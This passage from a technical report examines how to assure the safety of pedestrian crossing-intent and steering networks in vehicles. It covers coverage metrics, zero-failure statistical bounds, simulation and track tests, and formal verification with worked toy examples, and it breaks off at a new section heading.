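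That chance ranged from 11 to 44 per cent, depending on the starting situation. It was 20 per cent when the robot started with nothing nearby. Nine steps at a constant 1 per cent would give only about 9 per cent. The rest comes from the robot moving into riskier situations, an effect that a plain checklist would miss.

The numbers themselves deserve little weight. Proma and colleagues call the assessment preliminary and give neither the number of test runs nor the length of a step in seconds. They also do not explain the odd result that starting with only another robot nearby was the riskiest, while starting with an obstacle, a person and another robot nearby was the safest.

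Proma and colleagues' treatment of unvisited cells is a bigger concern for anyone applying the method to pedestrians. They assumed that no test had encountered the four situations with an obstacle in a doorway, and removed those situations from the model, so the calculation treats them as impossible. They acknowledge that this can omit rare but dangerous cases. In a pedestrian grid, the same step would remove the case of a child running out at night if no test had included it. It would be more cautious to keep the cell and assume a high failure rate until somebody tests it.

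### Two kinds of coverage

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover from how much of the recorded driving the list of scenarios describes. If the list contains only "pedestrian crosses from the kerb", it could have examples in every kind of light and weather and still not describe people in the same video who walk out between stationary cars.

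For coverage of the domain, they attach tags such as "car" or "changing lane" to each scenario and count examples:

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of scenario types)

N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios of type C with tag L, and n is the number of examples wanted for each pairing. The minimum stops a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another. Suppose n is 10 and the counts are:

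| | Child | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from near side | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| Crosses from far side | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The capped counts add up to 45 out of a possible 60, so coverage is 75 per cent. Because the formula counts each tag separately, the tests could reach 100 per cent without including a single case of a child crossing on a rainy night.

They measure coverage of the recorded driving as the share of moments that match at least one listed scenario. They tried both measures on drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, using 10 scenario types and 18 tags. Every pairing had at least ten examples, so coverage of the domain was 100 per cent at n = 10, but only about 75 per cent of the moments matched a listed scenario. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised that to 100 per cent, and so would adding a category as vague as "driving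 on motorway".

Another of their measures would work better for pedestrians, who do not appear in those recordings. It gives the share of nearby road users who take part in at least one listed scenario. The share of moments can count a moment as covered because the car ahead is braking, even if a child at the kerb matches no listed scenario.

High coverage is also only weakly related to good performance. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) searched about 250,000 driving scenes from Singapore and Boston for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection. Between 2 and 3 per cent of the scenes matched none of them, including one that appeared to be in a car park. They then trained a path-planning network on the Singapore data and tested it on Boston. For each scene, they calculated a score that rose with its coverage in the training data and fell with its complexity.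 The network's errors tended to be lower when the score was higher, but the correlation was only about −0.1, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in error.

### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated above a set level. It comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers check which lines of code have run in order to find untested ones. But activating a neuron once doesn't test it in the same sense as running a line of code, because the neuron's effect depends on what the other neurons are doing.

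Suppose a toy network has one neuron that activates in darkness and another that activates when the pedestrian runs. Testing it with someone walking at night and someone running by day activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent, but neither test shows what the network outputs for someone running at night. Counting combinations of active neurons would expose this gap, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ on-off combinations, far more than the pedestrian grid has.

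Unrealistic inputs can also raise neuron coverage, since an image of random noise may activate neurons that no street scene does. The measure does not account for whether the output was right. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, lists neuron activation among proposed measures and notes that calculating them requires analysing the network itself, which an outside tester may not be able to do. High neuron coverage is not good evidence of safety, though a neuron that no test activates may indicate a gap in the tests.

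### Encounters without a failure

Visiting a situation once shows little about how often the car would fail there. Suppose the car fails in a share p of its encounters with pedestrians and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

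If a system has no failures in n encounters, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Painsky (2022) derives this "rule of three" in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. A bound of one in a million therefore requires three million encounters without a failure. At ten relevant encounters an hour, one car would need about 34 years of continuous driving. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the total needed to 4.7 million encounters.

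The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5 per cent of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

The rule suits rare failures of the whole vehicle, such as not yielding to someone who has stepped into the road. It is little use for a crossing-intent predictor's individual answers, because a network that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of judging ten independent clips correctly.

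Testing each cell separately to a bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean encounters per cell, or 2.9 million for the 972-cell grid. If testers want 95 per cent confidence that all 972 bounds hold at once, the usual correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/972. This raises the 3 in the rule to 9.9 and the total to about 9.6 million.

### Encounters of a new type

However many encounters testers record, some types will be missing. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet seen:

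chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of encounters)

If 150 of 10,000 recorded encounters are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 150/10,000, or 1.5 per cent. We can estimate this by treating each recorded encounter in turn as the new one and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 150 of them it does not, so 1.5 per cent of the encounters were new relative to the rest.

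This is a high rate for a safety argument. If new types keep appearing at about the same rate, roughly 15,000 of the next million encounters would be of unseen types. If the car failed in one in a thousand of those, it would fail 15 times, far above a target of one failure per million encounters.

The estimate depends on how finely testers define a type. If the only type is "a pedestrian crosses", the chance of meeting a new one is zero, but if types include coat colour and the exact angle of approach, almost every encounter is new. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided the data finely by activity, sensor angle and intensity of movement, about 95 per cent of it fell in types with fewer than five examples. They also point out that merging types can only make coverage look better. A low Good–Turing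 estimate is therefore reassuring only if the types separate the situations in which the car behaves differently.

### Changes of city, season or software

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that encounters are independent and come from the same mixture the car will meet later. The rule of three also assumes that the car's chance of failure stays the same. Fifty drives past the same school on one rainy afternoon are not fifty independent tests, so the true bound is looser than 3/50.

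A change of season can break the assumptions even if the car and the streets stay the same. Suppose the car fails in one in ten million encounters by day and one in 100,000 at night. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at night, its overall failure rate is:

0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.6 in a million

In winter, when perhaps 30 per cent happen at night, the same car fails about 3.1 times in a million. A summer test could correctly support a claim of less than one failure in a million, but that claim would be false in winter.

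The mixture of encounters also differs between cities. In the data that Braat and colleagues used, the car was approaching a pedestrian crossing in about 3 per cent of the Singapore scenes and 15 per cent of the Boston scenes. A new city may also have types of encounter that never occurred in the old one, and a Good–Turing estimate from the old city does not account for them.

New software can change the failure rate in every cell. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rate as new and unknown after the network is thoroughly retrained or moved to another country. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing. Starting from zero every time may be too strict, and Zhao and colleagues offer a method for carrying over some confidence from the old version if engineers can justify their assumptions about how the two versions are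 related. They also suggest that a simple safety system without machine learning might keep the vehicle's overall failure rate roughly constant through small updates.

### Simulated pedestrians

Simulation can cover scenarios that are too rare or dangerous to test on the road. Riaz, Wielgosz and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model*, built a tool called ARCANE on the driving simulator CARLA. The user writes a script that sets where pedestrians walk, and the tool varies their appearance and speed, films them from a simulated car and labels each frame as crossing or not crossing. They used it to make PedSynth, a dataset of 947 clips, each about 20 seconds long, from about 400 simulated locations in varied light and weather. In some clips, pedestrians turn back halfway across a lane.

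They trained a small network that receives only body pose and tested it on real video from JAAD and PIE. The "always crossing" figures below are estimates based on the share of labelled test frames that show crossing.

| Training data | Accuracy on JAAD | Accuracy on PIE |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "crossing") | 80% | 63% |
| PedSynth | 79% | 63% |
| The matching real dataset | 80% | 68% |
| PedSynth and the matching real dataset | 86% | 71% |

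These labels count people already in the road as crossers, so the scores are not comparable with the benchmark's. Riaz and colleagues conclude that PedSynth is effective for training, especially when combined with real video. The result for the combined training data supports this conclusion, but the network trained only on simulated people did no better than the fixed guess. The scores may also contain errors, since one reported F1 is higher than both the precision and the recall it should lie between.

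The study also found that a small difference between simulation and reality can make predictions worse. CARLA provides the exact positions of a pedestrian's joints, but software has to estimate them from real video. When the researchers trained on the exact positions, F1 on real video fell by about ten points on JAAD and six on PIE.

It is harder to establish whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. A pedestrian scripted to walk out whatever the car does cannot represent someone who waits at the kerb to see whether the car slows. Programmers can make simulated pedestrians react to the car, but they then need to compare those reactions with recorded ones, such as the shortest gap in traffic people accept. If every simulated pedestrian waits for a five-second gap, a million encounters without a failure provide no evidence about someone who takes a three-second gap.

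Simulation is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they happen. In search-based testing, a program varies conditions such as the pedestrian's speed, the angle of approach and the moment of stepping out. It runs a batch of closed-loop tests and scores each one, perhaps by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. It then makes small changes to the most dangerous cases and tests again, so each batch tends to come closer to a collision than the last.

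A collision found this way is useful evidence if a real person could move like that. However, the share of searched tests that fail is not a failure rate for the road, because the program searches for failures. The rule of three also doesn't apply if the search finds nothing, since the tests are not independent samples of real encounters. For tests that a program generates at random, *STADS* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate to put an upper limit on the chance that an error remains undiscovered. That limit applies only to tests the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover behaviour the programmers left out.

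### Track tests at night

Track tests use real cars and sensors but cover very few cells. Hsu analysed tests run in 2020 on eleven cars of that model year, each with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The cars drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin with swinging arms that crossed from either side, stood facing away or walked away. Testers repeated the runs by day and on an unlit track at night, with low-beam and high-beam headlights. They recorded whether the car gave a collision warning but did not score the braking.

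The results for the crossing mannequin varied greatly between cars:

| Warnings given | Day | Night, high beam | Night, low beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven cars | 96 of 104 | 79 of 96 | 54 of 81 |
| Car 1 | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| Car 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| Car 6 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 8 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the results for cars 6 and 8. If light made no difference to car 8, a split as extreme as ten out of ten by day and none out of five on low beam would occur about once in 3,000 sets of tests. Car 8's owner's manual listed darkness as a limitation. Car 6's manual mentioned severe weather, short pedestrians and people carrying luggage, but not darkness, so a tester who built a grid of scenarios from it might have left out night tests.

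Hsu also found that warnings were inconsistent between crossing and non-crossing mannequins. By day, car 4 never warned about a crossing mannequin but warned in all six runs where the mannequin stood still or walked away. Car 7 warned in all eleven crossing runs but in only one of the five other runs.

Hsu attributes the inconsistency to the uncertainty of neural networks, but a whole-vehicle test cannot establish which component was responsible. The cars are also several years old, and a warning system may not include a crossing-intent predictor. The tests do show how much a result can change from one cell of a grid to the next. Even within a cell, ten runs can prove little. Car 8 gave a warning in all ten daytime runs, but the exact version of the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on its failure rate.

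## Formal proofs over ranges of inputs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated region. A test of a crossing-intent predictor checks one walking speed at a time, but a proof can cover every speed between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second. Researchers have proved properties of small networks that steer cars or forecast traffic, but nobody appears to have published a proof about a complete crossing-intent network. The most accurate of these networks are very large for today's proof tools, and anyone attempting a proof must first define the region and the property mathematically.

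### A predictor small enough to check by hand

A toy predictor with arbitrary weights is enough to show how the proofs work. Its inputs are the pedestrian's distance to the kerb, d, in metres, and speed towards the kerb, v, in metres per second. Two hidden units turn them into a score:

h₁ = ReLU(d + v − 1.8)

h₂ = ReLU(d − v)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.35

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns a negative number into zero and leaves any other number unchanged. A positive score means "will cross". For someone 1.2 metres from the kerb who walks at 1 metre per second, h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.55.

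The property to prove is that the score is positive for every pedestrian who is 1.0 to 1.5 metres from the kerb and walking towards it at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver finds the true lowest score by treating each ReLU as a switch. A unit is "on" when its input is positive, so that it passes the input through, and "off" when it outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed every switch, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, and the lowest value of a linear formula is easy to find. Two units give four cases:

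| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Lowest score in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2v − 1.45 | 0.15 |
| on | off | d + v − 1.45 | 0.55 |
| off | on | v − d + 0.35 | 0.15 |
| off | off | 0.35 | never occurs |

The lowest score is 0.15, for people who walk at 0.8 metres per second, so the property holds. If the solver had found a negative score, it would have returned the distance and speed that produced it. Developers can add such a counterexample to their tests or training data.

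Many exact solvers use mixed-integer programming, which gives each undecided unit a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. The input to h₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.7, so its constraints are:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ d − v, h₂ ≤ 0.7a, h₂ ≤ d − v + 0.2(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces h₂ to equal d − v, and setting it to 0 forces h₂ to be zero. The solver searches the combinations of zeros and ones and discards a whole group when a quickly computed bound rules out a counterexample in that group.

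Each extra unit can double the number of cases. For a network with 5,152 ReLU units, which is tiny by current standards, that number is 1,551 digits long. Solvers skip nearly all of the cases because many units cannot change state within a small region, but the search can still take hours or never finish.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids the search by passing a range of inputs through the layers to get a range that must contain the output. The simplest version uses plain intervals. In the toy region, d + v − 1.8 lies between 0 and 0.9, so h₁ does too. Similarly, d − v lies between −0.2 and 0.7, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 0 − 0.7 + 0.35 = −0.35.

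This result is inconclusive. No pedestrian in the region has a negative score, but the bound is negative because the calculation combines the lowest h₁, which occurs 1.0 metre from the kerb, with the highest h₂, which occurs 1.5 metres away. Nobody can be at both distances at once. Bounds of this kind can be too wide but never too narrow, so a positive lower bound proves that every score in the region is positive, while a negative one may only mean that the method was too crude.

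Cutting the region into pieces makes the bounds tighter. If d is between 1.0 and 1.125 metres, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.325, so the score is at least 0.025. If d is between 1.125 and 1.25, h₁ is at least 0.125 and h₂ is at most 0.45, so the score is again at least 0.025. The remaining two pieces give the same bound, which completes the proof.

A better method keeps formulas instead of single numbers. Over its range in this region, h₂ never rises above the straight line (7/9)(d − v + 0.2). Putting that line in place of h₂ gives:

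score ≥ (2/9)d + (16/9)v − 1.606

This is lowest at d = 1.0 and v = 0.8, where it equals 0.039. One pass is now enough because the formula preserves both units' dependence on the same d. CROWN, a widely used family of algorithms, applies this idea to whole networks.

The proof covers only inputs inside the region. Someone 1.5 metres from the kerb who walks at 0.6 metres per second gets h₁ = 0.3, h₂ = 0.9 and a score of −0.25, which means "will not cross". At that distance, the answer changes to "will not cross" below 0.725 metres per second, only slightly below the slowest speed in the proof. That answer might be sensible, because this person needs 2.5 seconds to reach the kerb, but the proof provides no evidence about it. A developer who described the toy network as "verified for walking pedestrians" would mislead people who walk with a frame, because they may walk more slowly than the proof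 covers.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used bound propagation to look for failures between test conditions, though in networks that steer a car rather than predict whether pedestrians will cross. They trained four networks to steer a simulated car from camera images at a constant 32 km/h. Two drove on a highway and two on an arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other was also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The researchers kept the networks small, at between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, because proofs take more computation as networks grow.

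They needed a way to describe bad visibility as a region of inputs. The usual choice is to let every pixel vary a little on its own, but a region wide enough to include a night scene would also include pictures that no camera could take. They instead rendered the same view twice from exactly the same camera position, once clear and once degraded, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

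A single variable, s, replaces thousands of pixels. The analysis split the range of s into 16 pieces, used CROWN to bound the steering in each piece and kept the worst bound. With only four pieces, one of the bounds exceeded the limit by 7 per cent.

The limit came from the width of the lane. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side, and a steering error of δ radians held for T seconds moves a car sideways by roughly

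y = V²T²δ / (2L)

where V is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. With T set to 1.85 seconds, the largest acceptable error is about 0.84 degrees. The researchers compared this limit with the change in steering averaged over the whole route, because an error that lasts for one frame barely affects the car's path. When they tried using the worst single frame instead, the method rejected networks that drove well.

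They also drove three laps in each condition. The bound is zero by definition in clear conditions, which leaves twelve meaningful comparisons:

| Training and test condition | Highway: driving | Highway: proof | Arterial: driving | Arterial: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | stayed in lane | succeeded | left lane | failed |
| Clear only, night | left lane | failed | left lane | failed |
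| Clear only, low sun | left lane | failed | left lane | failed |
| Mixed, fog | stayed in lane | succeeded | stayed in lane | failed |
| Mixed, night | stayed in lane | succeeded | stayed in lane | failed |
| Mixed, low sun | stayed in lane | succeeded | stayed in lane | succeeded |

The proof and the drives give the same result in ten of the twelve cases. They differ in the other two because the proof covers more conditions than a drive does. It lets s take a different value at each of 133 camera positions along the arterial road, so it includes fog that thickens and thins from moment to moment in the most harmful pattern. Such patterns exceeded the limit by 18 per cent in fog and 21 per cent at night, although no constant value of s did.

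Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each position would make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. But because the criterion is an average, the worst pattern takes the worst strength at each position, so there are only 133 separate problems. Running the network on ten blends at each position would take 1,330 runs and no driving, and would probably give a good estimate of the worst case. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between those ten.

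On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear conditions did worse in intermediate fog and low sun than at full strength. Its average steering change was 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times the limit in full-strength low sun, so it would have passed a check at full strength in both. But the change peaked at 1.01 times the limit in fog, at s = 0.41, and at 1.87 times the limit in low sun, at s = 0.60. If crossing-intent predictors behave like this, a network could pass tests at noon and at midnight and still fail at dusk.

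The road evidence for these intermediate failures is indirect, because nobody drove the car at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60. The car left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, but those laps were at full strength, where the calculated change was within the limit. Ghalan and colleagues say the intermediate results explain the lane departures, but something else must have contributed. One possibility is that averaging hid some of the drift, since a long drift to the left on one bend cancels out a long drift to the right on another. The method also measures only how far the steering moves from what the same network does in clear conditions, not how good that steering was. The mixed network passed the proof for low sun on the arterial road, yet it used up the entire 0.67 metres when it drove there.

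Another weakness is that the researchers fitted T, set at 1.85 seconds, to the highway laps, using the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane. Some of the agreement between proof and driving on the highway therefore comes from the fitting. The arterial road is a fairer test because they reused the same value there, and proof and driving agree in four of its six cases. They report that the highway results hold over a wide range of values. The fog result on the arterial road is much more sensitive, because lowering T to 1.83 seconds would bring it back within the limit. The low-sun result would still exceed the limit at 1.5 seconds.

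Finally, blending two pictures only approximates real changes in weather and light. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. As the sun sinks, shadows move and lengthen, but in a blend they fade in at their final positions. The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. This suggests that inaccuracies in an imitated scene can affect the network's output, so the half-strength blends could be misleading too.

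The approach could still be applied to pedestrians. A simulator could render the same half-second of walking by day and by night, and a verifier could then check whether any blend of the two renderings gives a crossing score below the braking threshold.

### Earlier proofs about driving networks

The difficulty of proving anything about a traffic predictor was already clear in 2017. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a network that took 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, and output a probability distribution over possible manoeuvres. They wanted to show that it would never suggest a fast move to the left when another vehicle was there. Using mixed-integer programming, they searched for the highest average leftward speed that versions of different sizes could suggest:

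| Network | Highest leftward speed | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | not found | timed out |

For the largest network, the proof showed only that the sideways speed never exceeds 3 metres per second, and it took three hours. This bound has little practical use, because a car moving sideways that fast would cross a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. The table also shows that networks trained on the same data can have very different worst cases. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, so these times are out of date.

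For camera images, the region itself is hard to describe, because no simple formula on pixels picks out the images in which the road bends to the right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next point the car should steer towards. They trained a second, small network as a classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the values of the neurons near the Audi network's output. The solver then looked for neuron values for which the classifier indicated a right-hand bend but the Audi network steered left.

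The proof covered only the last few layers, which made the problem much smaller but also made the proof conditional. The researchers recorded the range of neuron values that the training images produced, and in some cases the range of differences between neighbouring neurons, then proved the property within those ranges. A runtime monitor, a component that checks values while the car drives, would have to warn whenever an image produced values outside these ranges. The proof also assumes that the classifier is right, so it doesn't cover any right-hand bend that the classifier misses.

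Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. The classifier for other vehicles in adjacent lanes did no better than chance, probably because the network had already discarded information it did not need for steering. A classifier for "the pedestrian is looking at the car" might fail in the same way if the crossing-intent network made little use of gaze.

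### Proof tools in the training of an intention classifier

The work closest to crossing intent concerns people who work beside robots. In *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, Liu and Liu (2021) used verification to improve a classifier, not to certify it. In one experiment, a person assembled objects from LEGO pieces. A network with 32 hidden units used about a third of a second of wrist movement to predict whether the person was assembling, reaching for a piece, retrieving one or doing something else.

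For each training example, a verification tool searched for the smallest change to the movement that would alter the network's output. If the change was tiny, the altered movement kept its old label. Otherwise, an expert decided what the altered movement showed. The researchers then added the new examples to the training data and repeated the process.

After 5,000 rounds of training, the classifier was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for one trained in the ordinary way. Part of that gap was due to overfitting, as the ordinary classifier's accuracy had peaked at 86 per cent after 1,000 rounds. In another experiment, a network used camera images to predict whether someone wanted a robot to hand over a tool. It was right 91 per cent of the time with the method and 87 per cent with ordinary training. The method took considerably more computing time and human effort.

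These results show that a solver can find useful training examples, but they do not prove that either classifier is safe. They also reveal a problem with local robustness, the property that researchers most often prove. A model is locally robust if small changes to an input do not change its output by more than a set amount. Slightly changing a photograph's pixels hardly ever changes what it shows, but a shift of a few centimetres in movement data may be either measurement noise or the moment at which someone starts to reach. In the lecture slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) therefore asks whether a model of human behaviour should be robust around every recorded movement. A pedestrian's first half-step off the kerb is also a small change, and a predictor that ignored it would be dangerous.

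### Properties worth proving

The main objection to formal proofs in this field is that they cover only regions and properties that someone could specify, while the dangerous cases are likely to be ones nobody thought of. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore tend to prove properties of small regions around recorded examples.

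Those regions cover very little of the input space. Suppose someone proved, for each of the 4,770 training examples in PIE, that a boxes-only predictor is robust to changing each of its 64 input numbers by up to 1 per cent of its full range. The proofs would cover about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ of the possible inputs. They would leave out inputs that real pedestrians could produce by walking differently from the people PIE recorded in Toronto.

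Some simple, useful properties can be stated without defining a realistic pedestrian. ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, has been a standard proof problem for years. Its designers wrote rules for it, including one that forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An equivalent rule for pedestrians would require a high output for anyone already in the carriageway.

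Another property that could be proved is monotonicity, which means that the output never moves in the wrong direction when one input changes. For example, the score should not fall when a pedestrian walks faster towards the kerb and everything else stays the same. In the four formulas in the toy predictor's table, the score changes by 2, 1, 1 or 0 for each unit of speed. None of these is negative, so the property holds for every possible input, not just those in a chosen region.

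The same table shows that the toy network fails a similar test for distance. When h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the score is d + v − 1.45, which falls as the pedestrian gets closer. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second scores 0.95 at 1.2 metres from the kerb and 0.75 at 1.0 metre. Both cases are inside the region where the earlier proof succeeded, but that proof is still correct because it was about a different property.

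Engineers can also prove that a predictor is stable under tracking noise. In each of the toy's four formulas, errors of up to 0.05 metres in distance and 0.05 metres per second in speed change the score by at most 0.1. Since everyone in the proved region scores at least 0.15, errors of that size cannot turn a "yes" into a "no". For a real predictor, engineers could measure how much the tracker's boxes jitter and prove stability for jitter of that size. Requiring stability for larger errors would risk making the network ignore real movement, a problem that Liu and Liu found.

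Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe targeted robustness, a more selective form of robustness that rules out only the worst mistake. In their example, a network predicts whether a driver's reaction time will be slow, medium or fast, and the proof shows that no small change to the input changes a prediction of "fast" to "slow". For a pedestrian who is clearly going to cross, a proof could allow the score to vary as long as it never drops below the braking threshold. Grese and Pasareanu also suggest grouping similar examples that have the same label and proving the property around the centre of each group, which can give larger regions than proofs around single examples.

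These properties can be harder to state than they sound, because a network that receives bounding boxes has no input for "distance to the kerb". When a pedestrian moves closer to the road, the box shifts and usually changes size, so the engineer has to describe the combined change using the positions of the camera and the kerb. If that description is inaccurate, the proof may not hold for the pedestrian's actual movement.

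These proofs also do not establish that a predictor is accurate. A network that outputs 0.95 for everybody would be useless, but it would still be monotone, perfectly stable and correct about people in the carriageway. Proofs can rule out some absurd mistakes, including some that testers might never find, but tests on real pedestrians are still needed to show that the network can distinguish people who cross from those who don't.

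### Limits of scale

The annual competition for verification tools gives the best picture of the networks they can attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with repeated splitting, came first. These are some of the networks in the competition:

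| Task | Network type | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Classifying small photographs | convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying small photographs | transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying larger photographs | convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 |

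The table gives the sizes of the problems that the organisers set, whether or not the tools solved them. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, and these are far easier to verify than problems where the whole image can vary.

The proposer of one of the benchmarks ran the verification tool α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 images for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first classifier labelled 84 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. The tool proved that the label stayed correct for 66 per cent of the images when every colour value could change by up to 2 parts in 255, and it ran out of time on 7 per cent. On a wider version of the same network, it ran out of time on 14 per cent. When the changes could be four times as large, the tool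 found proofs for no more than 36 per cent of the images on either network.

By this measure, current tools may be able to verify some simple crossing-intent predictors. Sixteen frames of bounding boxes and body pose make 640 numbers, about as many as the sensor readings in the aircraft-parts problem, which also cover a stretch of time. If such a predictor had a modest number of ReLU units, current tools could reasonably attempt it.

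The most accurate crossing predictors are transformers, which use attention to weight the frames. Attention is much harder to bound because computing the weights involves exponentials, division and multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. Unlike a ReLU, these operations aren't piecewise linear, so an exact solver can't split them into a finite number of linear cases.

Simple bounds also lose the constraint that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose two frames each have a raw attention score between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so the bounds allow any total between 0.24 and 1.76. This slack grows as it passes through later layers. With 16 frames, a single attention head computes 256 raw scores, and a transformer has several heads in each of several layers.

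The competition's transformers show how much researchers have to simplify. Their designers cut them to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to bound. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly, and the problems allow each colour value to change by just 1 part in 255.

Video is harder to verify because it has so many pixels. Sixteen colour crops of 224 by 224 pixels contain 2.4 million numbers, and sixteen full frames of the Toronto video contain nearly 100 million. If each number can vary separately, small uncertainties accumulate until the bounds are too wide to be useful. Blending between two versions of a clip reduces the input to one variable, but the verifier still has to track the effect of that variable's range through the whole network. Methods that sample inputs can handle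 larger networks, though they give a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Even a small network can be hard to verify. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built one with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a toy track in images 112 pixels wide. Several tools returned errors because they did not support its layers. Another tool produced bounds, but when the brightness of each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale, they placed the centre of the track anywhere between pixels 9 and 107. At 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, though loose bounds could produce the same result. Tools have since improved, and the 2026 winner supports the kinds of layer that caused the errors.

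### The verified network and the one in the car

A proof applies to a particular file of weights and usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a car's computer rounds numbers. The rounding error is normally tiny, but it can change the answer when a score is very close to the threshold. The competition had to write special rules for this in 2026, because a counterexample could be valid in one program's arithmetic and fail by less than 0.0001 in another's. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, such as a score above 0.01 instead of above zero. Compression is a bigger concern. Developers often compress a network to make it run faster on board, and the compressed version is a different network that needs its own proof.

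The verifier can also contain bugs. To catch them, the competition includes problems with known answers. It awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Checking verifiers may become more important as people write them in new ways. The program that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant.

After a network is retrained, the old proof no longer applies, but engineers can run the same check on the new weights without collecting new encounters, which a road test would require. For the steering networks, each check took Ghalan and colleagues a few minutes on one graphics processor.

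## Statistical guarantees from samples

A statistical guarantee is a bound on error that holds with a stated confidence for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Engineers obtain one by running the network many times and analysing its outputs, so the method also works for networks too large for an exact proof. The guarantee allows a small share of failures, and that share applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Researchers have used three main methods for pedestrian prediction, nearly always with trajectory forecasters, which predict a path, rather than crossing-intent predictors.

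### Random errors in a recorded walk

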